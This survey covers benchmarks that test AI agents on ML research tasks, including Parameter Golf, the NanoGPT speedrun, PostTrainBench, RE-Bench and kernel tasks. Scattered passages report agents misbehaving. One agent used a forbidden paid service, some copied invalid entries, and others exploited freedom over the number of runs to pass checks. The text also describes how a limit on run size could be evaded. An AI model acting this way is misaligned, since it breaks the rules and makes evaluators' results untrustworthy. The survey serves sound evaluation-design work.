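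Contestants limited the damage from rounding in two ways. Quantization-aware training rounds the weights each time the model makes a prediction during training, which steers training toward weights that still work after rounding. Rounding has no useful gradient, so the program computes the updates as if no rounding had taken place. GPTQ, a method published in 2023, rounds the weights after training and chooses the rounded values so that each layer's output changes as little as possible. Contestants also replaced the program that compressed the weight file with a better one, Brotli, by changing a single line of code.

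Reusing layers saves bytes. In an eleven-layer model, running two of the layers twice adds no weights but increases the compute for each step by about 18%. Training time is also limited, so the gain has to outweigh the lost training steps. OpenAI's *What Parameter Golf taught us* highlights one entry that repeated layers 4 and 5 but started doing so only midway through training, so the early steps took less time. That entry also gave the repeated feed-forward networks partly separate weights. The 38 entries that tried using one shared layer for the whole model did badly.

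The larger vocabulary uses more of the size limit, but its longer tokens let the model cover more text per prediction. If the embedding vectors keep 512 dimensions, a vocabulary of 8,192 tokens needs 4.2 million embedding weights. At six bits each, these take up 3.1 million bytes, almost a fifth of the file, compared with 0.4 million bytes for the baseline's vocabulary. Even so, 351 submissions switched to the larger vocabulary.

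One of the largest gains came from changing only the evaluation. The baseline cut the evaluation text into blocks of 1,024 tokens and scored each block separately, so the first tokens in each block had almost no context. Contestants instead moved a 1,024-token window forward 64 tokens at a time and scored only the new tokens, each with at least 960 tokens of context. This improved the score by 0.032, about a fifth of the contest's total gain, but took sixteen times as much computation during evaluation. The extra computation used none of the ten minutes allowed for training.

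### What the 2,037 pull requests show

Contestants entered by pull request, a public proposal to add code to a project. Paudel and Sheshappanavar collected all 2,037 pull requests, reduced them to 1,810 distinct submissions and found usable scores for 1,430. They discarded 48 scores below 0.9 because they suspected that validation text had leaked into training. They then searched titles, descriptions and settings for keywords to record which of 84 techniques each submission used.

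The best verified score fell by 13.6%, from 1.2244 to 1.058, and most of the improvement came in the first five days. Paudel and Sheshappanavar divide the contest into three phases:

| Dates | Best verified score | Improvement per day | Typical additions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18–23 March | 1.224 → 1.12 | about 0.02 | Six-bit weights, overlapping evaluation windows, averaging of weights |
| 23 March–22 April | 1.12 → 1.064 | about 0.002 | Larger vocabulary, reused layers, better file compression |
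| 23–30 April | 1.064 → 1.058 | under 0.001 | Statistics of word sequences, further test-time training |

OpenAI also accepted a score of 1.057 that it received on 1 May. A single technique rarely improved the score by more than 1%, so the total improvement came from many small steps. Some of the early steps only fixed weaknesses in a baseline that the study calls deliberately naive.

To rank the techniques, the study compares the average score of submissions without a technique to the average of those with it:

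Δ = (mean score without) − (mean score with)

A positive Δ means that users of the technique did better. N-gram backoff has the largest Δ, 0.180. That is more than the gain over the whole contest, so Δ can't be the technique's own contribution. Submissions that use late techniques also contain everything found earlier, while the group without them includes all the weak entries from the first week.

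Paudel and Sheshappanavar therefore repeated the comparison among the 429 submissions that scored below 1.10. Most of the apparent gains shrank to about zero. GPTQ, Brotli, reused layers and the two commonest kinds of test-time training even came out slightly negative. N-gram backoff kept a Δ of 0.080, and four other techniques kept between 0.025 and 0.032:

- a mixture with PPM, a text-compression method from 1984 that predicts from recent sequences of bytes
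- Gated DeltaNet, which replaces attention with a running memory of fixed size
- value residuals, which add the first layer's attention values to those of later layers
- stochastic weight averaging, which averages the weights from several points in training.

An n-gram model predicts the next item by counting what followed the same few items earlier. Backoff means that it falls back on a shorter sequence when it has no count for the longer one. Contestants mixed its predictions with those of the neural network:

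p = λ · p(neural) + (1 − λ) · p(n-gram)

Suppose λ is 0.9 and the text repeats an unusual name. If the network gives the right continuation a probability of 0.02 and the n-gram model gives it 0.6, the mixture gives it 0.078, and the loss falls from 5.6 bits to 3.7. If the n-gram model is completely wrong, the mixture's loss is only 0.15 bits higher than the network's alone. The n-gram counts need no learned weights, which helps when every weight takes up part of the file.

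The Δ of 0.080 is weaker evidence for n-gram backoff than it appears. Every submission in the second comparison scored below 1.10, so this Δ puts the average n-gram entry below 1.02, but OpenAI verified no score below 1.057. Much of the advantage must therefore come from scores that contestants reported themselves. Also, only about 5% of the 429 submissions used the technique.

The second comparison may also understate the benefit of the common techniques. It selects submissions by their scores, so it would miss the benefit of a technique that lowered many entries' scores from 1.15 to 1.09. The few entries that got below 1.10 without GPTQ must have been unusually good in other ways. Paudel and Sheshappanavar call their measure observational and say that only rerunning submissions with one technique switched on or off would show its effect. Their labels are also uncertain. They describe SmearGate,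 a popular addition, as a filter for noisy activations, whereas OpenAI describes it as blending in the previous token's embedding.

Contestants in the study got ahead mainly by finding wasted bytes and unused evaluation time in the budget, and seldom through a new architecture. The strong entries did not share a single recipe. The twelve most common techniques occurred in 222 different combinations, and the most popular accounted for only 6% of these entries. According to the study, the best settings would probably shift if the limits became tighter or looser.

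### Copied entries and test-time training

Most contestants told OpenAI that they had used coding agents. OpenAI credits the agents with making experiments easier to run and drawing in more people, but many of the entries they helped produce were small changes to the leading entry. This spread good ideas quickly, but when an entry that broke the rules got an unusually good score, other agents sometimes copied it and refined the invalid method. Hundreds of entries arrived on some days, too many for OpenAI's staff to read, so they built a program on Codex, OpenAI's own coding agent, to flag suspicious ones for human review.

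An agent given Parameter Golf today faces a different task from the one contestants faced in March, when the rules were new. It may have trained on more than two thousand earlier attempts, including the invalid ones, or it can look them up.

Test-time training, in which a program keeps adjusting the model's weights as it works through the validation text, caused some of the hardest disputes. OpenAI accepted a version that scored each chunk of a document before adapting the model to that chunk, and reset the weights at the end of the document. Each prediction then depends only on earlier text, as the formula for bits per byte requires.

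In *Record*, minh-stakc (2026) went through each document five times and counted only the scores from the last pass, which gave 0.8186. By then the weights had already been fitted to the tokens the model was supposed to predict, and an organiser closed the entry as "equivalent to training on test". An entry by ndokutovich (2026) was harder to judge. It trained on validation text before rounding the weights and scored 1.0600. The contestant withdrew it when another contestant objected, then reopened it on 10 April because someone else had submitted the same method, and asked for an official ruling.

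The published accounts leave the boundary unclear. Paudel and Sheshappanavar credit the last records to a variant that they describe as adapting the model to the whole evaluation text before scoring. Taken literally, this is what the organiser had rejected in March, but their description may be loose. An evaluator could avoid the problem by freezing the weights after training, but this would also rule out the legitimate version and so change the best solution again.

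### When training data is scarce

*NanoGPT Slowrun* makes almost the opposite trade, limiting the training text to 100 million tokens but leaving compute unlimited. In March 2026 its organisers reported that an ensemble, a group of separately trained models that predict jointly, had matched an ordinary model trained on a billion tokens. The ensemble's members had 1.8 billion parameters each and 18 billion in total. At two bytes per parameter, the ensemble would take up 36 billion bytes, more than two thousand times the limit in Parameter Golf.

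Models this large can memorise so little text, so the settings have to change as well. Kim, Kotha and colleagues, in *Pre-training under Infinite Compute*, studied training with fixed data and unlimited compute. Adding parameters or more passes over the data made their models overfit, meaning that they improved on the training text and got worse on unseen text. The cure was weight decay, which pulls every weight slightly towards zero at each step. The best amount was 30 times the usual one. With it, the loss fell steadily as the models grew, along a curve of the form

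L(N) = E + A / N^α

where N is the number of parameters and E, A and α are fitted constants. When compute is free, comparing two methods at one model size says little, so the researchers compared the values of E, the loss that each method would approach with unlimited parameters.

An agent that recalled the standard weight decay would do badly here, and one that had read this paper would have a head start.

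### Predicting a run from smaller ones

In RE-Bench's scaling-law environment, the agent predicts the best width and number of steps for a large training run. METR caps the agent's own runs at 10¹⁶ FLOP, a fiftieth of the target run, so the agent has to forecast from smaller runs instead of training several models at full size and picking the best.

With a fixed FLOP budget and a fixed number of layers, doubling the width roughly quadruples the FLOPs per token, which leaves about a quarter as many training steps. The usual way to choose the width is to find the best width at several small budgets and fit a power law, h = k · C^a, where h is the width, C is the number of FLOPs, and k and a are constants.

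Suppose that the best width is 128 at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 224 at 10¹⁶. The exponent a is then log₁₀(224/128), or 0.243, and the predicted best width for a budget fifty times larger than 10¹⁶ is 224 × 50^0.243, or about 580. If noise in the runs had made 256 look best at 10¹⁶, the exponent would be 0.301 and the prediction about 830. A 14% error in one measurement would therefore cause a 43% error in the prediction. More small runs at more sizes would reduce this error, so the agent has to divide its time between covering a wide range of sizes and repeating runs to average out the noise.

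METR uses its own full-size runs to determine the loss at the chosen setting. The score also depends on the error in the predicted loss, so an agent can choose a good setting and still lose points for a bad prediction. The method is public, since laboratories have published scaling laws for years, but the right numbers depend on METR's own training code and data.

The limit works only if the agent obeys it. An H100 at 40% of its peak speed would finish the forbidden run in about 20 minutes, although a small model would probably run below that speed and take longer. An evaluator has to log the size of every run, because an agent could easily use the forbidden run to test its answer and then present that answer as a forecast.

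### Hours on a single GPU

Other evaluators fix the total computing time and leave most other choices to the agent. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) gives an agent ten hours on one H100 to post-train a small language model, which means teaching a model that only continues text to answer questions and follow instructions. It uses four base models of 1.7 to 4 billion parameters and seven tests, including mathematics, programming and health advice. In each run, the agent works on one model and one test. It gets no starting code or data but may search the web. It may not train on test questions, alter the scoring program or submit a different model. If a language model acting as judge finds a breach, the run receives the base model's score.

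The overall score is a weighted average in which the weight of test i is proportional to

1 / (score of the official assistant model − score of the base model)

The developers' assistant versions outscore the base models by 84 points on function calling (writing correct commands for other software) and by 28 on graduate-level science, so a point gained in science counts three times as much as one gained in function calling.

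In March 2026 the best agent, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 23.2%, compared with 7.5% for the base models and 51.1% for the official assistants. Part of that gain was easy to get, because the base models often fail only by answering in the wrong format. Showing them a few worked examples, without any training, raised their score to 18.1%.

More recent agents have closed much of the gap. In a comparison under the same budget, *TrainExplorer* (2026) reports 36.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 39.0% for its own system. That system uses GLM-5.2, which scored 31.7% in the ordinary Claude Code program, but it chooses methods from a library of over 300 papers and changes one component per experiment. In a test on the smallest base model, removing the choice of methods from the library cut the score from 37.8% to 32.5%, so published techniques evidently still help considerably under this budget.

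Developers use thousands of GPU-hours for general post-training, but ten can be enough for a narrow goal. One agent trained Google's Gemma-3-4B to 89% on function calling, while Google's own assistant version scored 67%. Google wanted a model that was good at many things, so the result does not show that the agent was better at post-training.

How an agent spends its time can matter as much as the method. In one run, Claude Opus 4.5 started training on 203,178 programming examples, which would have taken almost 15 hours. Training stopped after nearly six hours, with 38% done and less than four hours left for the agent. The agent then cut the data to 20,000 examples, later used 30,000, and finished with 37.3% of the test problems solved.

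Rank and colleagues also varied the time limit. With one hour, agents averaged 10–12%. Claude Opus 4.5 stopped improving after about five hours, while GPT-5.1 Codex Max kept improving up to ten. The researchers also tried 20 hours, but abandoned that limit because agents often quit before using even ten. A budget can therefore limit the best possible solution even when the agent doesn't use all of it, and raising it then measures persistence more than research skill.

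Long runs also increase the risk that a model will break the rules. About two and a half hours into one run, GPT-5.1 Codex Max noted that it was not allowed to generate training data with OpenAI's paid service. Around the seventh hour, after several failed attempts, it did so anyway. Rank and colleagues think the rule had probably dropped out of the model's context window.

Much shorter limits make it harder to recover from a bad choice. *1GC-7RC* (Kampa, Deuser and colleagues, 2026) sets seven tasks, from language modelling to forecasting electricity data, and allows 40 to 120 minutes for each on one A100, an older Nvidia GPU. The agent has no web access and, except in one image task, must train models from scratch. Seven agents made five attempts at each task. Qwen 3.6+ launched the most training scripts, often 20 to 30 on the heaviest tasks, but came last overall, while Claude Opus 4.7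 launched the fewest and came first.

Kampa and colleagues conclude that a well-tuned older design often beats a modern one that can't be trained properly in the time available. Their clearest example is a 24-layer language model by Qwen 3.6+ that did no better than an eight-layer one by Kimi K2.6. But the language task doesn't consistently support this conclusion, because Kimi K2.6 used a modern design and on average beat Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, which kept to the older one. The overall ranking also needs careful reading because it averages each agent's relative improvement over the baseline, and image classification, where the baseline was weak, accounts for almost half of Claude Opus 4.7's total.

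Some agents found the same gaps in the rules as the contestants in Parameter Golf. In the image task that allows pretrained weights, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had its model average predictions over the original picture and two mirrored copies, which added computation at evaluation. In one attempt at the language task, GPT-5.5 combined four small language models with an n-gram model. It could use four because Kampa and colleagues limit training time but not file size.

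## Speeding up a training loop

Parameter Golf fixes the training time and ranks entries by how well the resulting model predicts text. In a training-speed task, the evaluator instead supplies a working training script and sets a target loss, and the score is the time the script takes to train a model to that loss.

An improvement can usually be expressed as a lower loss in the same training time or as less time to reach the same loss. Recursive's *First Steps Toward Automated AI Research* (2026) reports that the company's automated system entered a contest with a five-minute training limit and lowered the best score from 0.9372 bits per byte to 0.9109. Recursive also describes this gain as a 1.3-fold speedup to the same loss. A drop of under 3% in the score corresponds to about 23% less training time because loss falls very slowly late in training. This makes time a sensitive measure, but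 small random differences in loss also produce noticeable differences in time.

### Rules and records of the NanoGPT speedrun

The speedrun's main track uses eight H100s, and its target loss of 3.28 matches the loss of a model like GPT-2 small that Andrej Karpathy trained with his llm.c code. BlinkDL's *Modded-NanoGPT-RWKV* includes a copy of the rules from late 2024. Apart from setting the target and banning changes to the data, those rules only limited models to about 124 million active parameters per token. Contestants could choose the batch size, which is the amount of text in each training step.

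*Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* gives the limit as at most 124 million active parameters. The total can be higher, because each token uses only its own row of the embedding matrix, so a large table of embeddings hardly counts. In November 2024 contestants stopped sharing one matrix between the input embeddings and the output layer. With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens and 768 numbers per token, this added some 38 million parameters to the model but almost none to the active count.

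| Date | Time | Main change or claimant |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | 45 min | Karpathy's script |
| June 2024 | 31.4 min | Newer architecture, tuned learning rate |
| 4 October 2024 | 24.9 min | Muon |
| 8 November 2024 | 7.8 min | 16-bit activations, after several other changes |
| January 2025 | about 3 min | Many contributors |
| Autumn 2025 | 2 min 20 s | Many contributors |
| March 2026 | 1.43 min (86 s) | Last record in METR's first count |
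| June 2026 | 77.5 s | Recursive's system, against an earlier 79.7 s |
| October 2026 | 6.7 s | Herman Brunborg, against an earlier 39.9 s |

METR credits 36 contributors with the 77 records up to March 2026. It later counted 82 records and a total speedup of 33x, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become*.

The latest time, 6.7 seconds, is a contestant's own claim. Brunborg (2026), in *N-gram hinted language modeling*, attributes it to "retrieval-augmented n-gram hints" and calls it a larger improvement than all the others since 2025 combined. This is true as a ratio, since going from 39.9 to 6.7 seconds is a factor of 6.0, while the earlier records in his list went from 214.2 to 39.9 seconds, a factor of 5.4. The earlier records saved far more seconds, however. Judging by its name, the method seems related to the n-gram mixtures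 in Parameter Golf. A network that receives n-gram predictions doesn't have to use training steps to learn common phrases. A table of n-grams would also use little of the parameter limit, for the same reason that embeddings do.

*The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (2025) turns the speedrun into 19 tasks, each starting from the script of a previous record. An agent that knows Brunborg's method could copy it into the March 2026 script and gain far more than contestants gained in all of 2025.

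### Steps and seconds per step

Training time is a product:

training time = number of steps × seconds per step

In each step the program runs a batch of text through the model, computes the gradient (the direction in which each weight should change to reduce the loss) and updates the weights. Contestants can make the model learn more from each batch so that it needs fewer steps, or make the same work in each step run faster.

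For the first six months, the number of steps can be separated from the time per step using the figures in BlinkDL's copy. Karpathy's script took 19,560 steps in 45 minutes, or 0.138 seconds per step. The 7.8-minute record took 3,242 steps, or 0.144 seconds per step. The number of steps fell by a factor of 6.0, while each step became about 5% slower. Contestants had also made the code faster in those months, but the better optimizer and architecture added more time per step than the faster code saved.

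The table below takes its times from Brunborg's list and BlinkDL's copy. The two middle columns follow from what each change does.

| Change | Number of steps | Seconds per step | Record time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muon as the optimizer | Fewer | Slightly more | 31.4 → 24.9 min |
| Newer version of PyTorch | Same | Fewer | 13.1 → 12.0 min |
| Lower cap on the output scores | Fewer | Same | 214.2 → 204 s |
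| Smaller batches | More | Fewer | 179.5 → 176 s |
| Computing while the GPUs exchange gradients | Same | Fewer | 179.4 → 178.7 s |
| Removing the first feed-forward network | More | Fewer | 163.9 → 163 s |
| Blending in the previous token's embedding | Fewer | Slightly more | 153.9 → 152.8 s |
| Computing the loss with 16-bit numbers | Slightly more | Fewer | 149.7 → 149 s |

Many changes improve one factor at the expense of the other. If a change adds a fraction a to the number of steps and removes a fraction b of the time per step, it helps when

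(1 + a)(1 − b) < 1

For example, a layer that takes up 3% of each step is worth removing if the model then needs 2.5% more steps, since training takes 1.025 × 0.97 = 0.994 times as long, but not if it needs 3.5% more. The contestant who removed the first feed-forward network had tested all the feed-forward networks and found that this one contributed least. He then added steps to recover part of the lost performance.

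*How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* describes how contestants also made early training steps faster than late ones. Attention takes longer to compute when its window covers more preceding tokens, so the autumn 2025 script started with short windows and widened them during training. Eight of its ten attention layers started with windows of 128 tokens, and the other two with windows of 384. These grew to 384 and 896 tokens after a third of the training, and to 640 and 1,408 after two thirds. After training, they grew to 768 and 2,560 for the final validation. The post estimates that changing the windows this way saved four seconds.

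He classes about 19 seconds of the savings as machine learning and 9 seconds as engineering. These categories don't correspond to taking fewer steps and spending less time on each step. For instance, updating the embeddings only on every other step counts as machine learning, but it saves time mainly because the GPUs exchange those gradients half as often. One engineering gain has no firm explanation: the script ran noticeably faster with 56 or 72 adjustable scaling numbers than with 64, which may be due to how the GPUs read memory.

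Speedups in contests on other problems can be split the same way. In *Speedrunning Tabular Foundation Model Pretraining*, contestants use one Nvidia L40S GPU to train a model that makes predictions from tables of data. The target is a fixed ROC AUC, the chance that the model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. The record fell from 74.32 minutes to 0.92, a factor of 81, and the winning script used 22 times fewer artificial training tables. If the time is proportional to the number of tables, the remaining factor of 3.7 came from processing each table faster.

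### How Muon works

Muon mainly reduces the number of training steps. Its developers report about 1.5 times better sample efficiency, so a model needs about a third less text to reach the same loss. Muon updates the weight matrices of the attention and feed-forward layers, while Adam still updates the embeddings and the output layer.

For a weight matrix W with gradient G, each update has four stages:

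1. Average the gradient with earlier ones: M ← μM + G, then N = G + μM, where μ is a number slightly below 1.
2. Divide N by the square root of the sum of its squared entries, which gives a matrix X.
3. Repeat five times: X ← 3.4445X − 4.7750(XXᵀ)X + 2.0315(XXᵀ)²X.
4. Change the weights: W ← W − ηX, where η is the learning rate.

The third stage is a Newton–Schulz iteration, which transforms a matrix using only multiplication and addition. Any matrix can be written as USVᵀ, where U and V consist of perpendicular directions and S holds the singular values, which measure how strongly the matrix acts along each direction. The iteration aims to set all the singular values to about 1, leaving UVᵀ. An ordinary update changes the weights mostly along a few dominant directions, whereas UVᵀ changes them equally along every direction.

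There is also a theoretical reason to use UVᵀ. For a small update −ηO, the loss falls by about η times the sum of the products of matching entries in G and O. UVᵀ maximizes this sum among all matrices O whose largest singular value is at most 1. Jeremy Bernstein and Laker Newhouse describe this as steepest descent in the spectral norm, and their draft led Muon's developers to try Newton–Schulz iterations.

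The iteration works because XXᵀX has the same U and V as X but the cubes of its singular values. Each round therefore leaves the directions alone and replaces every singular value x by

p(x) = 3.4445x − 4.7750x³ + 2.0315x⁵

For a singular value of 0.5,

p(0.5) = 3.4445 × 0.5 − 4.7750 × 0.125 + 2.0315 × 0.03125 = 1.722 − 0.597 + 0.063 ≈ 1.19

The next rounds bring it back below 1. A much smaller singular value rises quickly:

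| Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.19 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.94 | 0.77 |
| 0.01 | 0.034 | 0.118 | 0.400 | 1.09 | 0.70 |

The first value started fifty times larger than the second, and after five rounds it is only 10% larger. With more rounds, values keep moving between about 0.68 and 1.13 instead of settling at 1. Muon's developers accepted this in return for speed. Each round multiplies very small values by about 3.4445, the first coefficient, so five rounds multiply them by about 485. A textbook polynomial that converges to 1, (15x − 10x³ + 3x⁵)/8, multiplies them by only 1.875 per round, so five rounds would raise 0.01 to at most 0.23.

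The developers found in experiments that the uneven values hardly mattered, and later results mostly agree. A more accurate replacement called Polar Express cut the record from 149 to 148.6 seconds. In Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, an agent using the model Kimi K3 chose new coefficients to bring the values closer to 1, but the theoretically cleaner update did worse in training.

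The extra computation is small. For a square matrix with n rows, each round needs three matrix multiplications, or about 6n³ FLOPs. Training the same matrix on a batch of T tokens takes about 6n²T FLOPs. The overhead of five rounds is therefore

(5 × 6n³) / (6n²T) = 5n / T

With n = 768 and batches of about 524,000 tokens, the overhead is 0.7%, which fits the developers' figure of under 2%. But if each of the eight GPUs repeats the whole calculation while processing only an eighth of the batch, the overhead is almost 6%. Contestants soon divided the matrices among the GPUs, and the record fell from 15.2 minutes to 13.1. Removing a 6% overhead would not save that much, so either the small multiplications ran inefficiently or the record included other changes. In 2025 a contestant noticed that XXᵀ is symmetric and wrote a kernel that computes only half of it. The kernel and a change in how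 the script stores one weight matrix cut the record from 171.8 seconds to 169.

### Telling a real gain from a lucky seed

A random seed is the number a program uses to generate its random choices, such as the initial weights. Differences in the seed cause most of the variation in loss that makes repeat runs necessary in the speedrun. In late 2024, the rules included a suggestion that contestants aim for a loss of 3.278 to allow for this variation.

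Prime Intellect built a stricter check for its experiments, which used the speedrun track scored in steps. To claim a record, the agent runs a fixed program that trains the model eight times, with seeds the agent can't change. The eight losses must average below 3.27859, not just below 3.28. Prime Intellect says a script would pass by luck about once in a thousand attempts.

These figures imply that single runs with different seeds have a standard deviation, σ, of about 0.0013. A one-in-a-thousand result lies about 3.1 standard errors from the mean, and the standard error of eight runs is σ/√8, so the estimate comes from setting 3.1σ/√8 equal to the margin of 0.00141.

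Suppose a new idea lowers the true loss by 0.001. The difference in loss between one run with the idea and one without has a standard deviation of √2 × 0.0013, or 0.0018, so the better script would look worse about 29% of the time. With eight runs of each, this falls to about 6%, but the test takes eight times as much compute. Agents also try many ideas. If an agent tests a hundred useless changes once each and keeps the best, luck alone will make it look about 0.003 better than the original, three times the real gain in this example.

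The margin increases the number of steps a script needs to pass. The contest had accepted Prime Intellect's baseline script at 3,250 steps, but the same script needed 3,290, or 1.2% more, to pass the stricter check. Many of the speedrun's records beat the previous one by less than 1%, so an evaluator who demands strong evidence will reject some real gains, or at least make them look smaller.

Fixing the number of runs and their seeds stops an agent from adding runs until the average happens to be low enough to pass the statistical test. In earlier experiments, Prime Intellect's agents had exploited the freedom to choose the number of runs. The one remaining loophole is that an agent can make trivial changes to a script and submit it again. If the script's true average were exactly 3.28, a hundred such attempts would give it roughly a 10% chance of passing.

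Two training runs with the same seed can still end at slightly different losses, because GPUs don't always add numbers in the same order. Prime Intellect deliberately left this out of its instructions, and agents discovered it in 42 of about 100 runs. This noise is much smaller than the difference between seeds, so several agents began comparing two scripts on the same seed. Doing so cancels out any luck the scripts share, which lets the agents detect a small gain with fewer training runs.

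METR had the same problem on the main track. The Decoder reports that GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 seemed to speed up the script, but the gains disappeared when METR checked them carefully. METR estimates that people needed roughly 16 hours of work for each 1% of speedup, most of it on ideas that failed, so apparent progress comes much more easily from lucky runs.

When a task is scored by time, measuring that time adds uncertainty to the score. According to Brunborg's list, a change in how the contest measured time raised an existing record from 176 seconds to 179.8, and a newer version of PyTorch raised it to 180.8. The next three records together saved only 2.8 seconds. For precise timing, Jordan recommends Docker, which fixes the versions of all the software a program uses. An evaluator still has to time the starting script and the agent's script on the same machine, because a published record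 may come from a faster or slower one.

### RE-Bench and the laboratories' versions

In RE-Bench's training-script environment, the agent speeds up a script that fine-tunes a language model (trains an existing model further). METR's own solution is 2.9 times as fast as the original. The main difference from the speedrun is that the faster script has to behave like the original, whereas the speedrun accepts any model with a low enough loss.

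This condition rules out most ways of reducing the number of steps. Switching to Muon, using a smaller batch or removing a layer would change the weights. The agent has to reduce the time per step, for example by removing repeated calculations or time spent waiting for data. The evaluator doesn't need to average losses over many seeds, because a lucky seed no longer helps. But it does need to tolerate small differences, since a harmless change in the order of additions can alter the last digits of a weight.

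OpenAI keeps the speedrun's main track but reduces the hardware. Prime Intellect reports that OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 Sol describes a version with a single H100 and less than a day of running time. According to BlinkDL's copy of the instructions, a script can run on fewer GPUs with exactly the same loss curve because it processes the batch in several parts before each update. The number of steps therefore stays the same, but each takes about eight times as long.

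The smaller machine changes which improvements are worth making. Between July and September 2025, for instance, contestants gained time by speeding up the exchange of gradients between GPUs, which would not help on a single GPU. The time limit also restricts how much the agent can test. The March 2026 script would take about 11 minutes on one H100, so the agent could run it at most about 125 times in a day, and verifying a result with eight runs would take an hour and a half. Karpathy's original script would take six hours, so the agent could run it only four times, too few for an eight-run check.

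Anthropic's internal test changes more of the task. Prime Intellect describes it as speeding up a model on a CPU node, a computer without GPUs. GPU kernels and methods for dividing work among GPUs are useless there, but an agent can still apply general ideas such as avoiding repeated work. Anthropic reports that Claude's average speedup on its training code rose from about 3 times in May 2025 to about 52 times in April 2026. Machine Heart's *Recursive AI Takes Its First Step* repeats the later figure from Anthropic's essay *When AI Builds Itself*.

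Anthropic's speedup of 52 is not directly comparable with the 31 that the public contest had reached by March 2026, because the two have different starting points. Karpathy's 45-minute GPT-2 training script was already optimised for its hardware, while Anthropic's script may have contained more obvious waste. The rise from 3 to 52 is more informative if Anthropic kept the script and the machine the same, because the starting point then affects both figures equally. Both laboratories designed and ran the tests whose results they report.

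## Speeding up a kernel

Writing a faster kernel was one of many ways to save time in the speedrun, but in a kernel task it is the only goal. The evaluator supplies a slow program for one operation, and the agent has to write a faster one that produces the same output.

### What limits a kernel

An accelerator reads numbers from its main memory, computes with them and writes the results back. A kernel can be slow because it does too much arithmetic, because it moves too much data, or because parts of the chip sit idle while they wait for something. Arithmetic and data movement set a lower bound on the running time:

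time ≥ max(bytes moved / memory bandwidth, operations / peak arithmetic rate)

Suppose a kernel reads one billion 4-byte numbers, adds 1 to each and writes them back. It moves 8 GB, and an H100 moves at most about 3.35 TB per second, so the kernel needs at least

8 × 10⁹ / (3.35 × 10¹²) s ≈ 2.4 ms

The additions would take 0.1 ms even at a hundredth of the GPU's peak rate. Faster arithmetic would therefore not help, and an agent whose kernel takes 2.5 ms can barely speed it up further.

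If a second kernel then doubles every number, the two together move 16 GB and need at least 4.8 ms. A single kernel that does both operations while each number is on the chip still needs only 2.4 ms. Programmers call this fusion, and it is one of the most common ways to speed up machine learning code.

Other operations are limited by arithmetic. Multiplying two square matrices with n rows takes about 2n³ FLOPs but moves only 3n² numbers. With n = 4,096 and 2-byte numbers, an H100 needs at least 0.14 ms for the arithmetic and 0.03 ms for the memory traffic. If the first matrix has only one row, as when a language model generates one token at a time, the arithmetic takes a few hundredths of a microsecond and the memory traffic takes 10 microseconds. Changing only the input shape can therefore shift the bottleneck from arithmetic to memory.

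### RE-Bench's kernel environment

In RE-Bench's kernel environment, the agent writes a Triton kernel that applies a function to a long list of random inputs and computes the running totals. For the numbers 3, 1, 4, 1, 5, 9, the running totals are 3, 4, 8, 9, 14, 23. Each total depends on the one before it, so the obvious program does one addition at a time and leaves nearly the whole GPU idle.

The usual remedy is to cut the list into blocks. The blocks (3, 1, 4) and (1, 5, 9) have running totals of 3, 4, 8 and 1, 6, 15, which the GPU can compute at the same time. Adding 8, the last total in the first block, to each total in the second gives the right answer. It is better to make this correction while the running totals are still on the chip, because a kernel that writes them to main memory and later reads them back to correct them moves about twice as much data as necessary.

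METR's own kernel takes 1.6 ms, about a third of the supplied kernel's time. It is unclear how close this is to the lower bound, because METR's description gives the number of inputs as 10¹¹, which is probably a misprint. Reading that many single bytes would take 30 ms at 3.35 TB per second. Running totals are a textbook exercise in parallel programming, so indirect contamination is very likely, but an agent still has to fit the known method to METR's function and GPU.

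### The machine in Anthropic's hiring test

Anthropic has redesigned a kernel test several times to keep it hard for its own models. *Designing AI-resistant technical evaluations* (Hume, January 2026) describes the history of the test, which Hume wrote to hire engineers who make Anthropic's models run faster. About 1,000 candidates have taken it since early 2024. They may use AI tools, as they would on the job.

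The test runs on a simulated accelerator that Hume wrote in Python, with features like those of Google's TPU chips. According to *I tried Anthropic's Performance Takehome* (2026), it can start up to 12 arithmetic operations on single numbers, 6 on vectors of eight numbers, 2 loads from memory, 2 stores and 1 flow-control operation in each cycle. The programmer decides which operations share a cycle and which data to keep in a small, fast memory. The score is the number of cycles, which the simulator counts exactly.

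The task is to speed up a program that walks down a binary tree. Mintlify's *original performance takehome* explains that each step hashes a value and goes left or right depending on whether the result is even or odd. A walk that goes past the bottom of the tree restarts at the top. Paradigm's *About the Anthropic Take-Home Challenge*, which gives the rules of a public leaderboard for the test, specifies 256 walks of 16 steps each.

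That makes 4,096 steps, each of which looks up a number in the tree. At two loads per cycle, the lookups alone take 2,048 cycles. But *Anthropics Compiler Challenge* shows that a program can avoid many of them. Every walk starts at the same node, has only two possible positions after one step and four after two. The program can load these few values once and choose between them by arithmetic. The post counts 512 groups of eight lookups and finds it worthwhile to replace more than 280. With 280 replaced, the remaining lookups need

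(512 − 280) × 8 / 2 = 928 cycles

The replacements use up arithmetic and flow-control operations, so the programmer then has to keep all the units busy in nearly every cycle.

### Four versions of the test

The original version gave candidates four hours to speed up a program that did one operation at a time. They had to fix a bug and could then divide the work among several processor cores, use vector operations and pack more operations into each cycle. By May 2025, over half the candidates would have scored better by leaving the work to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. An early version of Claude Opus 4 then beat almost all of them within the time limit. Using a fictitious machine with no public solutions did little to protect the test from these models, because the techniques it required are standard in performance engineering.

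For the second version, Hume found where Opus 4 began to struggle and started the test there. He added features to the machine, removed the multiple cores because Claude had already solved that part, and cut the time limit to two hours. The test now depended less on writing a lot of code and more on finding clever optimizations.

This version lasted several months. Claude Opus 4.5 then reached the passing score in under an hour and stopped because it concluded, as most people had, that memory bandwidth made further progress impossible. When Hume told it what cycle count was possible, it found a way around the bottleneck, and after two hours it matched the best result a human had achieved in that time. That person had relied heavily on Claude 4. Hume does not name the trick, but replacing lookups with arithmetic is a likely candidate. An evaluator who tells an agent the reference score gives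 it much the same hint.

Hume considered two simpler fixes. One was to ban AI tools, but a ban would have been hard to enforce and would not have reflected the job. The other was to require candidates to do much better than Claude alone. But people typically spend half of the two hours understanding the problem, and he feared they would always be behind Claude and might do best by watching it work.

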